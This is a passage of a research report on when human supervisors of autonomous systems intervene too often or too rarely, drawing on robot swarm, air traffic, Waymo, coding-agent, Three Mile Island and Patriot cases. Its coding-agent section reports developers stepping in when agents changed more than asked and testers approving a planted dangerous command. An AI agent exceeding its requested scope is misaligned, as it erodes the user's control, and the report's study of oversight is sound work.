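### Fewer commands with worse results

In the swarm experiment described earlier with the theory, Walker and colleagues had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots towards hidden targets under three conditions. In the first, commands and pictures travelled instantly. In the second, commands and pictures each took 10 seconds to arrive, so an operator saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after giving it. The third had the same delay, but the display drew a pale shadow ahead of each robot to show where it would be if it kept its heading and speed.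 This shadow is a projection, the third level of the SAT model.

| Condition | Heading commands | Targets found (of 40) | Commands per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.81 | 19.86 | 1.40 |
| Delay | 17.76 | 16.71 | 1.06 |
| Delay with projection | 18.86 | 18.86 | 1.00 |

The last column divides one average by the other. The delay cut heading commands by more than a third, because operators waited to see the effect of each command before sending another. It also cut the number of targets they found by about a sixth, so judging the system by how rarely operators intervened would make the slow link look like an improvement.

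With the projection, people found about two more targets than with the delay alone and gave about one more command. If the display helped, it did so by making commands better aimed or better timed, not by leading operators to give fewer of them. The evidence for the improvement is weaker than a direct test of the projection against the delay alone would provide. Walker and colleagues instead tested each delayed condition against the one without delay. People found significantly fewer targets under delay without the projection, but the difference was not significant with it.

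One benefit of the waiting was that swarms stayed better connected in both delayed conditions, which fits the idea that a swarm needs time to settle. But the researchers did not determine whether any individual command was unnecessary. To do that, they would have had to rerun the swarm without each command, because the 40 robots were adjusting to one another.

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* comes closer to such a standard. The researchers designed a task in which the swarm changes shape, so that they could compare the time when people gave a command with the best possible time. People learned to approximate the best timing, and displays showing how close the robots were to agreement could improve their performance. Such a standard can be used to measure how much harm a premature command does, but it doesn't cover commands that were never needed.

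### Asking for approval too often

Operators of several vehicles may spend more time deciding whether to accept a new schedule than steering. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart studied operators who each supervised a network of different unmanned vehicles while software repeatedly worked out new plans. They varied how often the software prompted the operator to consider a new plan. The operator could accept the plan, reject it or try to change it by hand, and could ask for a new one at any time.

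Clare and colleagues report in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* that more frequent prompting worsened the performance of both the operators and the whole system. About 35 per cent of participants reported frustration in surveys after the trials. *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* also links poor performance to a lack of consensus about when to accept the prompts.

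A prompt of this kind both reports to the operator and requires a decision. Operators may change a schedule they might otherwise have left alone, and they have to study the alternative before they can dismiss it. The result therefore suggests caution about more frequent reporting, but it doesn't show that adding a reason to each prompt would do harm. Because the study compared prompting rates, it also doesn't show how many of the plans that operators rejected or altered were sound.

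In the follow-up, the researchers started operators at one of three prompting rates and let them choose another. Most operators changed the rate, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of their starting rate. The starting rate still affected how well the mission went, so letting operators change a bad rate did not fully undo its effect.

People may also overrule a planner because they disagree with its priorities. A planner scores possible schedules with an objective function, a formula that gives fixed weights to aims such as finding new targets or saving time. Toupet and his co-authors argue that fixed weights can make a planner seem opaque and can serve the operator badly when priorities change during a mission. They modified a simulation so that operators could change the weights. Changing the weights once might spare an operator from correcting one schedule after another.

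### Controllers who turn down sound advice

Air traffic controllers must turn or climb aircraft whose paths would bring them too close together. Software can propose a solution, but a controller may reject it even though it is safe. In the MUFASA project, Hilburn and others gave 16 controllers solutions that the controllers believed came from software. Some were disguised replays of the controllers' own earlier solutions. Controllers accepted these more often, and responded to them faster, than solutions that did not match their style.

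Even so, they sometimes rejected their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, ran simulations with 14 controllers to investigate why. They examined three possible causes:

- the controller might solve the same conflict differently on different occasions
- the controller might be biased against advice from a machine
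- the interface might present the solution in an unfamiliar way

The first cause matters to anyone who uses an operator's past decisions as the standard for sound decisions. If a controller would have turned the aircraft left on Monday and right on Tuesday, rejecting Monday's solution on Tuesday doesn't show distrust of automation, and an explanation would probably not prevent the rejection.

The European MAHALO project varied how well the advice matched the controller's style and how much of the basis for that advice the display showed. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sums up one of the resulting combinations as "It's doing a strange thing, but I understand why". Designers want the operator who watches a vehicle spiral up for a GPS fix to think the same thing.

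Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, using data from 32 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that managed routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The proposal matched the controller's own style, matched the group's typical style, or was an optimised solution that ignored their preferences.

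The display had three versions. The first showed a line for the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the third also added a written explanation that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations of style and display in two traffic situations.

Controllers had more choices than accepting or rejecting. They could:

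- accept the proposal as it was
- nudge it, for example by adding 5 degrees to the turn
- turn the same aircraft the other way
- change its altitude instead
- reject the proposal altogether, in Sweden only

A scale like this would also be useful for autonomous vehicles, since a single count of "interventions" wouldn't distinguish a nudge from an abort.

The style of the advice affected how much controllers accepted it, how strongly they agreed with it and how similar they found it to their own solution. The main effects Westin and colleagues highlight all concern style, not transparency. Among controllers who received the optimised advice, those whose preferred separation was closer to the software's responded more favourably.

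This suggests that explanations can't prevent every unnecessary intervention, because some result from disagreement rather than misunderstanding. A controller may understand that the software plans to keep two aircraft 6 miles apart and still want 8. An operator who thinks a 15-metre position error is small enough for today's survey will object to a climb for a GPS fix, however clearly the vehicle explains it.

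The experiment has two limitations. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in that person's solutions, and it may not have matched the person's style exactly. Also, none of the proposals was meant to be unsafe, though some were meant to suit a controller better than others. Advice in an operator's own style could lead them to reject fewer sound proposals, but it would also tend to repeat their mistakes, which they would find hard to notice.

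### A takeover that the driver has to make

An automated car may ask the driver to take over, and explaining that request is a different task from explaining why no takeover is needed. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) tested 23 young drivers in a simulator. A beep signaled that they had 15 seconds to take over before the car reached a construction zone. Depending on the condition, they also got a general warning 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation just after it, or the explanation in advance.

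Thirteen drivers ranked the advance explanation first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. Ratings of trust and overall workload did not differ significantly between conditions. Drivers rated time pressure lowest with the general warning, at 2.5 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.6 for the beep alone and more than 5 for either kind of explanation. One driver said an explanation after the beep distracted them so much that they forgot they were supposed to take over.

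The results cover preference, workload and trust. Every run required a takeover, so none of the takeovers were unnecessary. But the driver's comment suggests that an explanation could make an operator miss an intervention just by arriving when the operator needs to act.

### Reassurance, less attention or familiarity

Operators who intervene less after receiving explanations may understand the system better. They may also have become more reluctant to act, stopped watching, or got used to the system over the same period. These causes would produce different results, and the experiments above give some idea of which ones are responsible.

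In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, a reassuring explanation seems to have made people less forgiving of a robot's errors. People who knew what the robot was programmed to avoid gave it significantly higher malfunction ratings after an error than people gave a robot that made no errors. Without the explanation, ratings after an error fell in between and did not differ clearly from the others. The explanation gave people a standard for recognising a mistake. A message such as "everything is under control" gives them no such standard, so this result doesn't extend to every reassuring report.

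It is harder to rule out that reports make people pay less attention to the robot. In both dual-task experiments, paying less attention helps while the robot works but becomes dangerous when it fails. Rosenthal and Carter found no harm in their very easy detection task, and Zhu did not look for any. A stricter test would include failures that the report conceals, such as a robot announcing the right colour but collecting the wrong one, because only someone who still checks the robot can catch them.

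Familiarity is the best-supported rival explanation. By the third map, Rosenthal and Carter's participants played about equally well with or without the explanation, and Jiang and colleagues' experienced users waited longer than novices with the same display. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports a similar change among operators of real search-and-rescue robots, who watched the robots complete courses by themselves that were similar to ones the operators had supervised. One operator concluded that they had underestimated the robots and might rely on the autonomy more, although the robots' explanations had not changed.

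Comparing interventions before and after a new display is introduced will overstate its effect, because the operators gain experience in the meantime. A second group with the same experience and the old display would correct for this. An explanation whose benefit disappears after a few minutes helps little with something the vehicle does on every mission. It could still be valuable for rare behaviours, such as a change of route once a season, because an operator may never see them often enough to become familiar with them.

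Missed interventions also take many more observations to measure than these experiments had. Suppose operators miss 10 per cent of failures with an old display and 20 per cent with a new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this doubling at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.1(0.9)+0.2(0.8)\,]}{(0.2-0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

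failures with each display, and more if the same person contributes several. Rosenthal and Carter's groups each saw 60 errors. An experiment of that size could easily find "no significant difference" in missed failures while a new display doubled them.

### What the experiments measured

The table lists what each study found about the two kinds of error. A blank cell means the study's results include no measure of that error. The last two rows come from the adviser experiments described earlier.

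| Study | What varied | Unnecessary interventions | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and Carter | Explanation of what the robot avoids | | No slower to report errors |
| Zhu | No announcement, action, or action and reason | | |
| Jiang and colleagues | Operator's expertise | No rate, but novices' interventions gave no clear benefit on average | No rate, but few people caught the late mistake in one tunnel |
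| Walker and colleagues | Delay and projected positions | | |
| Cummings and colleagues | Frequency of prompts to replan | | |
| Hilburn and others (MUFASA) | Match with the controller's own solution | Controllers accepted their own solutions more often but still rejected some | |
| Westin and colleagues (MAHALO) | Style of advice and transparency | Acceptance depended on style | |
| Wiehr and colleagues | Advance notice and explanation of a takeover | | |
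| Wright and colleagues (convoy) | Reasons for advice | No clear change in good advice rejected | Less bad advice accepted with reasons |
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasons and uncertainty | Less good advice rejected | Less bad advice accepted |

Only the two adviser experiments varied an explanation and measured both errors, and neither asked people to decide whether to interrupt a vehicle.

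## Field trials, working fleets and accident investigations

Field records show how operators behave when a wrong decision could mean losing the vehicle or a day's work. They rarely show whether a better report would have changed a decision, because operators seldom run the same mission twice with different displays. The Charles River trial, for example, tested whether software could name a vessel's behaviour, but not whether this helped anyone supervise the vessel better. The most useful field records give some idea of what would have happened if the operator had done the opposite.

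### The same search with and without a supervisor

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson and colleagues sent teams of three or four ground robots through a test site in Brisbane to find objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor. They ran 12 missions of 30 minutes, with 16 objects in each. In half the missions, one of two expert operators could redirect the robots or drive them manually. In the other half, the operator could not intervene, although safety staff followed the robots with emergency stop buttons.

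The missions copied a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its rules let only one person per team communicate with the robots. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes this limit as a way to minimize human intervention.

Each row of the table compares two missions on the same course with the same operator. The counts come from the published mission tables.

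| Pair | Objects found with supervision (of 16) | Objects found without (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| **Total (of 96)** | **90** | **79** |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, apparently because they include two objects that the operator reported after time had run out.

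Supervision made no difference to the score in half the pairs, and most of its advantage came from one mission. In that mission, an obstacle had narrowed a passage, and the unsupervised robots did not explore the area beyond it. The operator, who could only watch, thought that a little manual driving or a couple of waypoints would have got them moving again. In the next pair, on the same course, the unsupervised robots found as many objects as the supervised ones. An operator who always intervened at that passage would have rescued some missions but also interrupted robots that were about to manage on their own.

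The totals probably overstate the value of steering the robots. In every mission the operator had to confirm the objects the robots detected, because their software raised many false alarms. In the supervised missions he could also correct a wrong label or location, but the rules forbade this in the other missions. At least one of the extra objects came from such a correction.

Supervision also took attention away from this other job. Operators took 103 seconds on average to look at a new detection when supervising and 68 seconds when not. They then took another 101 seconds to report the object when supervising, compared with 31 when not. Practice may explain part of the difference, since each operator did the supervised mission first.

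The interviews include examples of both kinds of error. One operator said he didn't think his hints to the robots were "necessarily necessary". Another interview concerned an earlier run in a cave, where operators took over because they lacked confidence in the software and damaged the robots by making them roll over. No explanation from a robot would have stopped one operator from wanting to intervene more often, which he blamed on his mood. He had had trouble with the robots and felt worse than the day before.

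Two other comments do concern reports. An operator watching an unsupervised mission expected the robots to run out of time because of the paths they chose, but they covered the area quickly. If he had been in control, a projected finishing time might have kept him from redirecting them. The other comment was about motor faults. The operator could discover a fault only by checking on the robot and seeing that it had not moved, so he asked for an alert. These comments suggest what to add to the display, but everyone used the same display, so the trial can't show how much either addition would have helped.

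### What scientists asked a rover in the Atacama

Operators may need different information as a robot does more by itself. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, observed scientists exploring Chile's Atacama Desert through a remote rover. The researchers studied how the scientists came to share an accurate understanding, or "common ground", about the rover's surroundings, plans and actions.

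When the rover mostly carried out detailed commands, the scientists had trouble largely with understanding its situation, because they lacked the context they would have had standing beside it. When it made more decisions itself, they increasingly asked why it had done something. For example, if a photograph of a rock were missing from the day's data, scientists who had specified every movement would ask where the rover was and where its camera was pointing. If the rover had chosen its own targets, they would also have to find out whether it had run short of time, classified the rock as uninteresting or failed to detect it.

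This observation supports giving reasons to people who supervise highly autonomous vehicles, and it comes from scientists doing real work rather than from interviews about explanations. However, it covers only one project, and the scientists were gaining experience as the rover changed, which could also have affected what they asked.

The same research group then tried to correct users' misunderstandings before the robot acted on them. In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008), users planned an exploration task with a "robot proxy", software that commented on their plans. People who used it performed better, worked more efficiently and understood the robot's abilities more accurately. The result supports giving explanations before a mission, but it doesn't show that these people would later interrupt the robot less often.

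### Replaying a takeover

A robotaxi company puts a trained driver at the wheel to take over if necessary until it trusts its cars to drive without one. After a takeover, as after an aborted dive, nobody can see what the vehicle would have done.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, estimates it by simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

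1. Put a simulated car in the real car's position at the moment of the takeover, with the same speed and acceleration. Run the software version that the real car was using, with the sensor data it recorded.
2. Check whether the simulated car's path ever overlaps the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
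4. If the two still touch, estimate from the speed and angle how severe the injuries would be.

The third step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, the Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and maintains the original speed, so a following motorist has no reason to slow down. If a simulation has the Waymo car slow while the following car repeats its recorded movement, the following car may run into it, although a real motorist would probably have braked.

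The company applied the method to 6.1 million miles of driving with trained drivers around Phoenix in 2019. The simulated car touched something in 27 cases, less than 0.1 per cent of those in which the driver switched the automation off. Drivers must therefore have switched it off more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles on average.

Four of the simulated collisions happened during right turns. Each time, the Waymo car was slowing to turn with its signal on, and another driver tried to pass it on the right. The trained driver took over. In the simulation of what would have happened otherwise, the car turned and hit the passing vehicle, so by this test the four takeovers were necessary.

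Some of the other 99.9 per cent may still have been necessary. Drivers switch off the automation for many reasons, and according to Schwall and colleagues only a tiny fraction of cases are related to safety. Calculating a rate of unnecessary safety takeovers would require the total number of safety takeovers. The test also counts only contact, so a car that ran a red light through an empty junction would pass.

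A takeover may have been a good decision even if the simulation shows it was unnecessary. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, then under the threshold from the theory, the driver should take over whenever the chance of a collision exceeds $1/1001$, or about 0.1 per cent. A driver who followed this rule perfectly could make hundreds of takeovers for each collision prevented. A better report would reduce that number by showing the driver earlier that, for instance, the car had already detected the cyclist they were worried about.

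Replay can't detect missed interventions, because it starts from moments when the driver acted. To find them, the company would have to look at the real collisions and simulate an earlier takeover. The cars had 20 actual contacts in these data, including one with nobody at the wheel. In 14 of the 20, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, and a person at the wheel could probably have done little to prevent that.

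The results also depend on how well Waymo predicts other people's reactions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that understanding those reactions correctly is critical to knowing whether a collision would have happened. Schwall and colleagues, who work for Waymo, describe their simulations as informative but not definitive. Waymo's models of human behaviour are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the 27 cases or the thousands in which the simulation showed no contact.

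The simulations cover only a few seconds after each takeover. Judging whether an operator needed to abort an underwater survey would mean simulating perhaps an hour, in currents that nobody measured. Jiang and colleagues could run their tunnel robot forward that far because its whole environment was already simulated.

### When the cars asked too often

Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver, but remote staff can still help them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally request confirmation from staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation surged, staff fell behind, and some cars waited so long that they added to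 the congestion. Waymo later paused the service and had the cars pull over.

According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, officials at a public hearing heard that at least three Waymo vehicles had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

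An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 staff can together answer 40 requests a minute, with each request taking 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, 10 requests a minute arrive and hardly any car waits. If 60 a minute arrive during a power cut, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue will wait 7.5 minutes before anyone starts on its request.

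Each request may have been reasonable. When a car's software has slight uncertainty about a dark junction, requesting help causes little delay if the answer comes at once. But the cars sent requests for the same reason at the same time, and each request lengthened the wait for the others. Testing one car with one attentive supervisor won't reveal this problem. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault.

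Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also gives staff fewer chances to catch a car that has misread a junction. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often staff had told a car not to proceed. If they refused only one request in 10,000, the confirmations were nearly useless, but if they refused one in 50, dropping them could be dangerous. Waymo's account doesn't include the refusal rate, the number of requests or how long cars waited.

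### Approving and interrupting software agents

The largest records of people supervising autonomous systems now come from programming. A coding agent uses a language model to write code and take actions such as running commands or changing files. By default, many agents ask the user to approve actions first, which corresponds to management by consent. The user can instead let the agent act without asking and interrupt if something looks wrong, which corresponds to management by exception.

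Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, including use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

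Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they supervise: new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when necessary. This is plausible, and it shows that more interruptions needn't mean less trust. Some of the increase may come from users interrupting actions they would previously have refused at a prompt. The experienced group also includes only people who kept using the product, and they may have supervised differently from the start.

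The interruptions don't all correct errors. Anthropic sorted 500,000 of them by apparent reason, using its own model to do the sorting:

- in 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction
- in 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much
- in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to carry on alone
- in another 7 per cent, the user wanted to take the next step personally
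- in 5 per cent, the user had changed the requirements

When a user stops an agent after changing their mind, the intervention is not unnecessary, but the agent has not failed either. Sorting interventions into needed and unneeded therefore works better for a survey vehicle with a fixed mission than for a task that the user keeps redefining.

Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent improved over those months, so staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct.

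Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later coding study that measured missed interventions directly. The 1,053 paid testers did not know what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

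In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of such requests, but even an attentive user should approve nearly everything if nearly every command is safe. The planted command is much stronger evidence of carelessness, although the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose. Anthropic gives no figure for harmless commands that these testers refused, so nobody can calculate how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones. The company published the result to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which is a reason to repeat the test independently.

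Users responded very differently when the agent presented a plan for a whole task, rejecting it 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections were probably ordinary requests for changes. But a plan is also much easier to judge than a single command that follows dozens of others, because it comes once, before the work starts, and describes what the agent intends in terms that users can compare with what they wanted. For an operator of underwater vehicles, this would favour a careful review of the mission rules before launch over a request for approval at every GPS fix.

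An independent survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that careful people behave in the same way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't itself make people careless, because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and grow tired of handling more requests.

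Respondents said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. When asked what would lead them to grant more autonomy, they said reliability, but in more than half of the answers they also asked for actions that were limited, observable or reversible. Being able to undo an action makes a missed intervention less harmful, so users need a stronger reason to step in, even if the agent's explanations stay the same. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers and relied on self-reports, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

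Outsiders can check some of this behaviour because public code repositories contain traces of agents' work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 real sessions, cites an earlier study of 6,000 sessions in which only 44 per cent of agent-written code survived into the final version. People evidently correct a great deal after the agent has finished, and counting interruptions misses these corrections. No comparable public record exists for robotaxis or underwater vehicles.

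### A warning that leaves the pilot in control

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up without asking the pilot to confirm, because the pilot would have no time to answer. It has saved pilots who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

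The system alerts the pilot with two arrowheads on the head-up display, a transparent screen between the pilot and the windscreen. The arrowheads move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act, and it takes over when they meet. A pilot flying low on purpose can see how much margin is left and pull up himself, and he can also override the manoeuvre. The display gives no written message or reason, but only one reason is possible, and the pilot can check it against the ground in front of him.

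In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) analysed what test pilots said about the system. The pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided needless activations, whether training had shown it to be reliable, and whether it manoeuvred much as a pilot would have. Air traffic controllers similarly prefer advice that matches their own style. The pilots did not fly both with and without the arrowheads, so their accounts can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of having so few needless activations.

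### Three Mile Island: an unnecessary override

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

A light in the control room had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only that the valve had received the electrical command to close, so it would have gone out even if the valve had jammed.

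About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor's cooling system. The system was losing water, but steam forming elsewhere in it was pushing up the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the system. The operators saw the level rising and concluded that there was too much water. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The core overheated and partly melted.

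The official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. They reduced it, which was an unnecessary intervention by this report's definition. They also failed to intervene when they should have, because they could have closed another valve behind the stuck one but didn't. Both errors came from the same mistaken understanding of the plant's condition, which led the operators to think that the valve was working properly and the pumps were not.

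The operators had evidence against that picture. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, which normally meant the valve was open. But valves had been leaking into the pipe for some time and its temperature was usually high, so they discounted the reading. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms had gone off.

Besides the light, the Commission criticised the operators' training, the written procedures, the layout of the control room and the failure to pass on a warning. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the result could be far worse at high power, but no new instructions reached the crew at Three Mile Island. The fact that two crews made the same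 mistake at different plants is good evidence that the problem lay in what the operators saw and had learned, but it doesn't show whether a light connected to the valve itself would have been enough without better training.

### The Patriot: wrong classifications that nobody stopped

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot's radar and software track objects in the air and classify them as, for instance, aircraft or missiles. The system can run largely automatically while a crew supervises it.

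The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew thought it was attacking them. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, but their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

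A report could have helped by showing how uncertain the classification was. The crew saw a track that met the criteria for a missile. They would have had better grounds for waiting if the display had also shown that an aircraft descending to land would meet most of those criteria, or that no other radar had confirmed the classification. This is speculation, and the display was one of several causes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working, and the battery had no direct links of its own to headquarters.

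On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In a 2005 report on the system's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. It found that this approach suited a war with heavy missile attacks better than the one they were fighting. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles.

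With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier will produce dangerous mistakes. If the system recognised all nine missiles and mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of the 13 tracks it labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. The error rate is invented, and many flights never came near a battery, but the example shows why a crew can't judge a classification from the system's general reliability alone. They also need to know how common friendly aircraft are in the area and what evidence the system has about the particular track.

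### Which errors lead to an inquiry

Accident investigators can question crews, recover logs and examine the control room, so they often learn more about a single decision than any experimenter does. But they choose their cases by outcome. The Patriot inquiries did not start from a count of all the classifications crews had reviewed, so they can't show how often a crew noticed a wrong classification and held fire. Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight, so they know which of the 100 alarms mattered.

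Accident reports make missed interventions look more common, relative to unnecessary ones, than they probably are. When an operator leaves a failing vehicle alone, the owner may lose it and will want to know why, whereas aborting a healthy vehicle's mission usually just means restarting the survey the next day. Three Mile Island is unusual because an unnecessary override caused a disaster.

Fleet owners could correct this by briefly investigating each abort. They would have to save the vehicle's plan, its sensor data and everything on the operator's screen at that moment, then inspect the vehicle and simulate what its software would have done next, as Waymo does. They could use the screen records to compare aborts made after the system stated a reason with aborts made when it showed only a track. They would also need to review a random sample of uninterrupted missions in the same way, because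 reviewing only aborts would not reveal cases where the operator should have intervened but didn't.
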